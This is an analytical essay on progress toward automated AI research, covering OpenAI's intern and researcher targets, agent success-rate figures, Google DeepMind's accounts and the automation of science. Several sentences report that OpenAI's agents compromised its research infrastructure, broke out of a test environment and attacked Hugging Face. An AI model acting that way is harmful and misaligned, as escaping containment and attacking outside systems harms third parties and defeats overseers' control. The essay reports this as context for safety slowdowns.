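On a strict reading, he forecast an AI that could replace a junior employee and work around the clock unsupervised. That hadn't happened by May 2026, and it still hasn't in December. The agent that fixed the delivery date may not investigate why three similar bugs have appeared since the warehouse moved, or remember the answer next month. Agents can run for weeks on some problems but fail on others after a few dozen steps. This standard is harsh, since companies shouldn't leave junior engineers unsupervised either. But junior engineers generally need less supervision as they learn the job, whereas an agent often needs someone to write down what it should have learned.

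Dean's comparisons of AI with average people and with experts raised the same difficulty. Economists similarly distinguish between tasks and occupations. In *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, Manyika told Newton that earlier research at the McKinsey Global Institute had found that AI could automate about 50% of tasks but only about 10% of whole occupations. He said that many more tasks had become possible to automate since then. METR's horizons are also about tasks, which is why Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people posting the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace workers.

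Hu also asked Dean for a prediction for 2027. Dean expected machine learning itself to become much more automated, with systems that split a problem into parts, run many experiments on each and combine the results into a better system. He thought the same method would work in any field of science or engineering with a measurable goal, though models might not be good at choosing which problems are worth solving. The following month he left Google to start Discovery Loop, which is built on that method.

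## Automating AI research: OpenAI's target dates and Google DeepMind's account

On a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was working toward an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" (Harvey, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, 2025) by March 2028. OpenAI says it met the first deadline.

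### How the definitions changed

OpenAI's account of what it was building shifted over the following year.

| When | The intern, due September 2026 | The researcher, due March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A research assistant at the level of an intern | Delivers larger research projects "autonomously" |
| March 2026 | An "autonomous" intern, for tasks that would take a person a few days | A full research system made up of many agents |
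| September 2026 | Does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment |

The March descriptions come from Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). The September descriptions come from *Research acceleration* (2026), a report OpenAI published on 6 September. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to follow human intentions.

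By September, OpenAI had dropped the word "autonomous" and added human direction and supervision. This may be only a change of emphasis, since OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, giving OpenAI good reason to stress supervision. But the new wording makes both targets easier to meet. Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had chosen the goal, defined it and then graded itself. This is fair, though the part about tasks lasting a few days was public six months before the deadline, so OpenAI didn't invent it afterwards to fit its results.

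The 2028 definition is more open to interpretation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a system that could set its own research questions, which OpenAI's wording doesn't require. If people are still choosing all the questions in March 2028, OpenAI could declare success while Kahn's readers would think it had failed.

### Chen's part in the dates

As joint head of research, Chen shares responsibility for meeting the targets. But Altman and Pachocki announced them, and OpenAI put no individual's name on the September report.

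A month before the livestream, Pachocki, Chen and colleagues (2025) discussed automated research in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, an episode of the investment firm a16z's podcast. In its description of the episode, the firm calls an automated researcher that can generate new ideas "the bigger bet" and mentions no date. Generating ideas is a much higher bar than the intern target, because an intern can be useful working on other people's ideas.

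In June 2026 Chen told Latent Space that models were getting closer to innovating on their own. This is compatible with OpenAI's plan to build an AI researcher by March 2028, but it isn't a personal forecast that the company will meet that date.

### Whether OpenAI has its intern

Altman repeated the claim at OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, as Constantin reported in *We now have an AI research intern* (2026). Part of the evidence for it was that, by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

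An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Kahn mistakenly described the figure as more than three days of "research output". As Popular AI explained in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026), the figure doesn't count discoveries or measure productivity. Suppose a researcher asks four agents to work out why a training run keeps crashing, and each runs for six hours. That is three agent-workdays, even if none of them finds the bug. If a better agent found it in ten minutes, the number would be lower.

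Spending figures have a similar weakness. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen (2026) in TechRadar. People tend to drop tools that waste their time, so the growth is some evidence that agents help, but these researchers aren't spending their own money.

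OpenAI's help desks provide better evidence. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in a main channel for technical questions, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. Agents seem to have taken over troubleshooting work that people were doing a year earlier.

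The most direct test is how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI estimated this in a follow-up published on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates without human intervention for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and four to eight hours. The last two rows below are a rough extrapolation that assumes the success rate keeps falling by the same proportion each time the task length doubles.

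| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 8–16 hours (extrapolated) | 7% | 27% |
| 16–32 hours (extrapolated) | 4% | 20% |

The November figures don't necessarily contradict the September announcement, even though agents fail at more than half of the tasks that last an afternoon. The figures count only tasks that agents finished alone, whereas OpenAI's definition allows a person to direct the intern throughout. The definition also sets no success rate, so the system only has to do some tasks that take a few days. On the extrapolation, agents would finish about a fifth of tasks that long without help.

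In its September report, OpenAI said that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents finished alone made up less than half of their successes, so they finished over 70% in total, including those where they had help. The actual total may be lower, because agents probably needed less help by then.

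The two claims are consistent, and OpenAI has probably met its own definition, although a manager would still find such an intern frustrating. The text of the September report also gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days, so outsiders have to take the most demanding part of the claim on trust.

The improvement since March may be smaller than it looks. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge which tasks succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, which can affect the overall success rate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An agent given equal numbers of each would succeed 52% of the time, while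 the same agent would succeed about 66% of the time if three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring.

Agents at OpenAI succeed half the time on tasks of roughly two hours, far below METR's time horizons of up to 27 hours. METR's newer tasks have checkable answers, while a researcher's request may depend on a half-finished experiment or something a colleague said last week. The gap is a reason not to treat time horizons as a measure of what agents can do in an office.

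### What is still missing for 2028

A researcher has to decide what is worth trying, while an intern can follow instructions. OpenAI found in September that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. In the November report, staff complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

They also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, although they credited people with the ideas OpenAI asked about from GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of early September. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These remarks are the best sign so far that the 2028 target is realistic, but they come from interviews, and "helped" could mean anything from proposing an idea to checking it.

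Even very good agents may speed up research less than expected. Suppose agents do 60% of the work on a project ten times faster, and people do the other 40% at the old speed. The project then takes 46% as long, so it is about 2.2 times faster. If the agents' share took no time at all, the project would still be only 2.5 times faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort. Computing power is another limit. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025.

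### A date that OpenAI might choose to miss

OpenAI says that whether and how to proceed must depend on its ability to keep people in control and on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". It also says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human involvement.

OpenAI has already slowed down once. In July 2026 it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Agents had also broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

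Two weeks is a short delay for a target that was still 18 months away in September. A restriction on one model may not slow research much either. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the computing power its researchers used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Their increased use of other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

Longer delays are possible. Pachocki wrote in September that he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". He thinks the main difficulty in automating AI research is keeping people involved in the process, and that achieving the automation is easier.

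If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, OpenAI may therefore say it decided to wait. Outsiders will find that easier to believe if the company announced the delay beforehand and named the safety test the system failed.

### Kavukcuoglu and the October report

Google DeepMind has published no comparable date, but in autumn 2026 it gave two accounts of how much AI was already speeding up its work, and they are hard to reconcile. On 29 November, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in Gemini's recent gains, with people still overseeing the process. About a month earlier, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report on one of its newest models, had found no significant speed-up.

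According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's help. The lab's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google put down to more computing power and organisational investment.

The two accounts conflict partly because they use words differently. Kavukcuoglu was describing a process that people oversee, which is much less than the full recursive self-improvement that OpenAI says it can't yet do safely. His description covers an AI system that writes code for its successor under human review, and Google was doing that in October.

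He may have been talking about a different kind of progress from the one in the report. The News International summed up his interview as *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Suppose a lab used to release a model every six months, each ten points better than the last, and now releases one every three months, each five points better. It releases models twice as often, but its capability index rises no faster.

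AI can also contribute a lot while the trend stays steady. Economists have worried for years that new ideas are getting harder to find. If each extra point on Google's index takes more work than the one before, the lab needs more and more work to keep improving at the same rate, and AI may be doing that extra work. Both Kavukcuoglu's claim that AI is important and the report's claim that progress hadn't sped up would then be true.

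AI's contribution may also have jumped between the report and the interview, but there was little time for that. Both accounts may be slanted. Kavukcuoglu was telling a newspaper that Google was back among the leaders. In a safety report, Google would have reason to be modest, since evidence that its models were speeding up their own development could lead to demands for stricter safeguards.

The evidence suggests that AI does much of the work at Google but has not yet sped up progress beyond its earlier trend. The October report should count for more than the interview because it contains measurements, whereas the interview's "major factor" could mean an effect of almost any size.

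A comparison with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, supports this. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this wasn't a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. But the finding suggests that a large speed-up would show in a lab's results, so if Google had one of that size, its index should have started rising faster.

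Kavukcuoglu may have said when he expects autonomous systems in his autumn interview with The Information, but its public summary doesn't include an answer.

### Dean and the automation of science

Dean wants to automate more than AI research. In August 2026 he gave a talk at Stanford on automating the scientific method, which is also Discovery Loop's longer-term aim. His prediction for 2027 covered only machine learning. He told Hu that the same method would work in other fields but did not say when.

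Other sciences will probably take longer to automate than AI research, because most of their experiments aren't run on computers. An agent can test 200 ways of training a small model overnight, but if it proposes 200 new alloys, someone has to melt, cast and stretch each one, and may first have to wait for a furnace.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied 15 million conversations with Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists. Respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to verify AI's output. More AI agents would lengthen that backlog unless laboratories could also run more experiments.

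Automated AI research can also speed itself up, since a better model may be better at designing the next one. Materials science wouldn't accelerate by itself in this way, because a stronger alloy doesn't help discover other alloys. Faster progress there would depend on improvements in AI and laboratory equipment.

Checking results takes time even in fields that need no laboratory. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematicians can find a wrong sign by reading, but researchers may have to run a trial lasting years to find a similar mistake in a theory about a drug.
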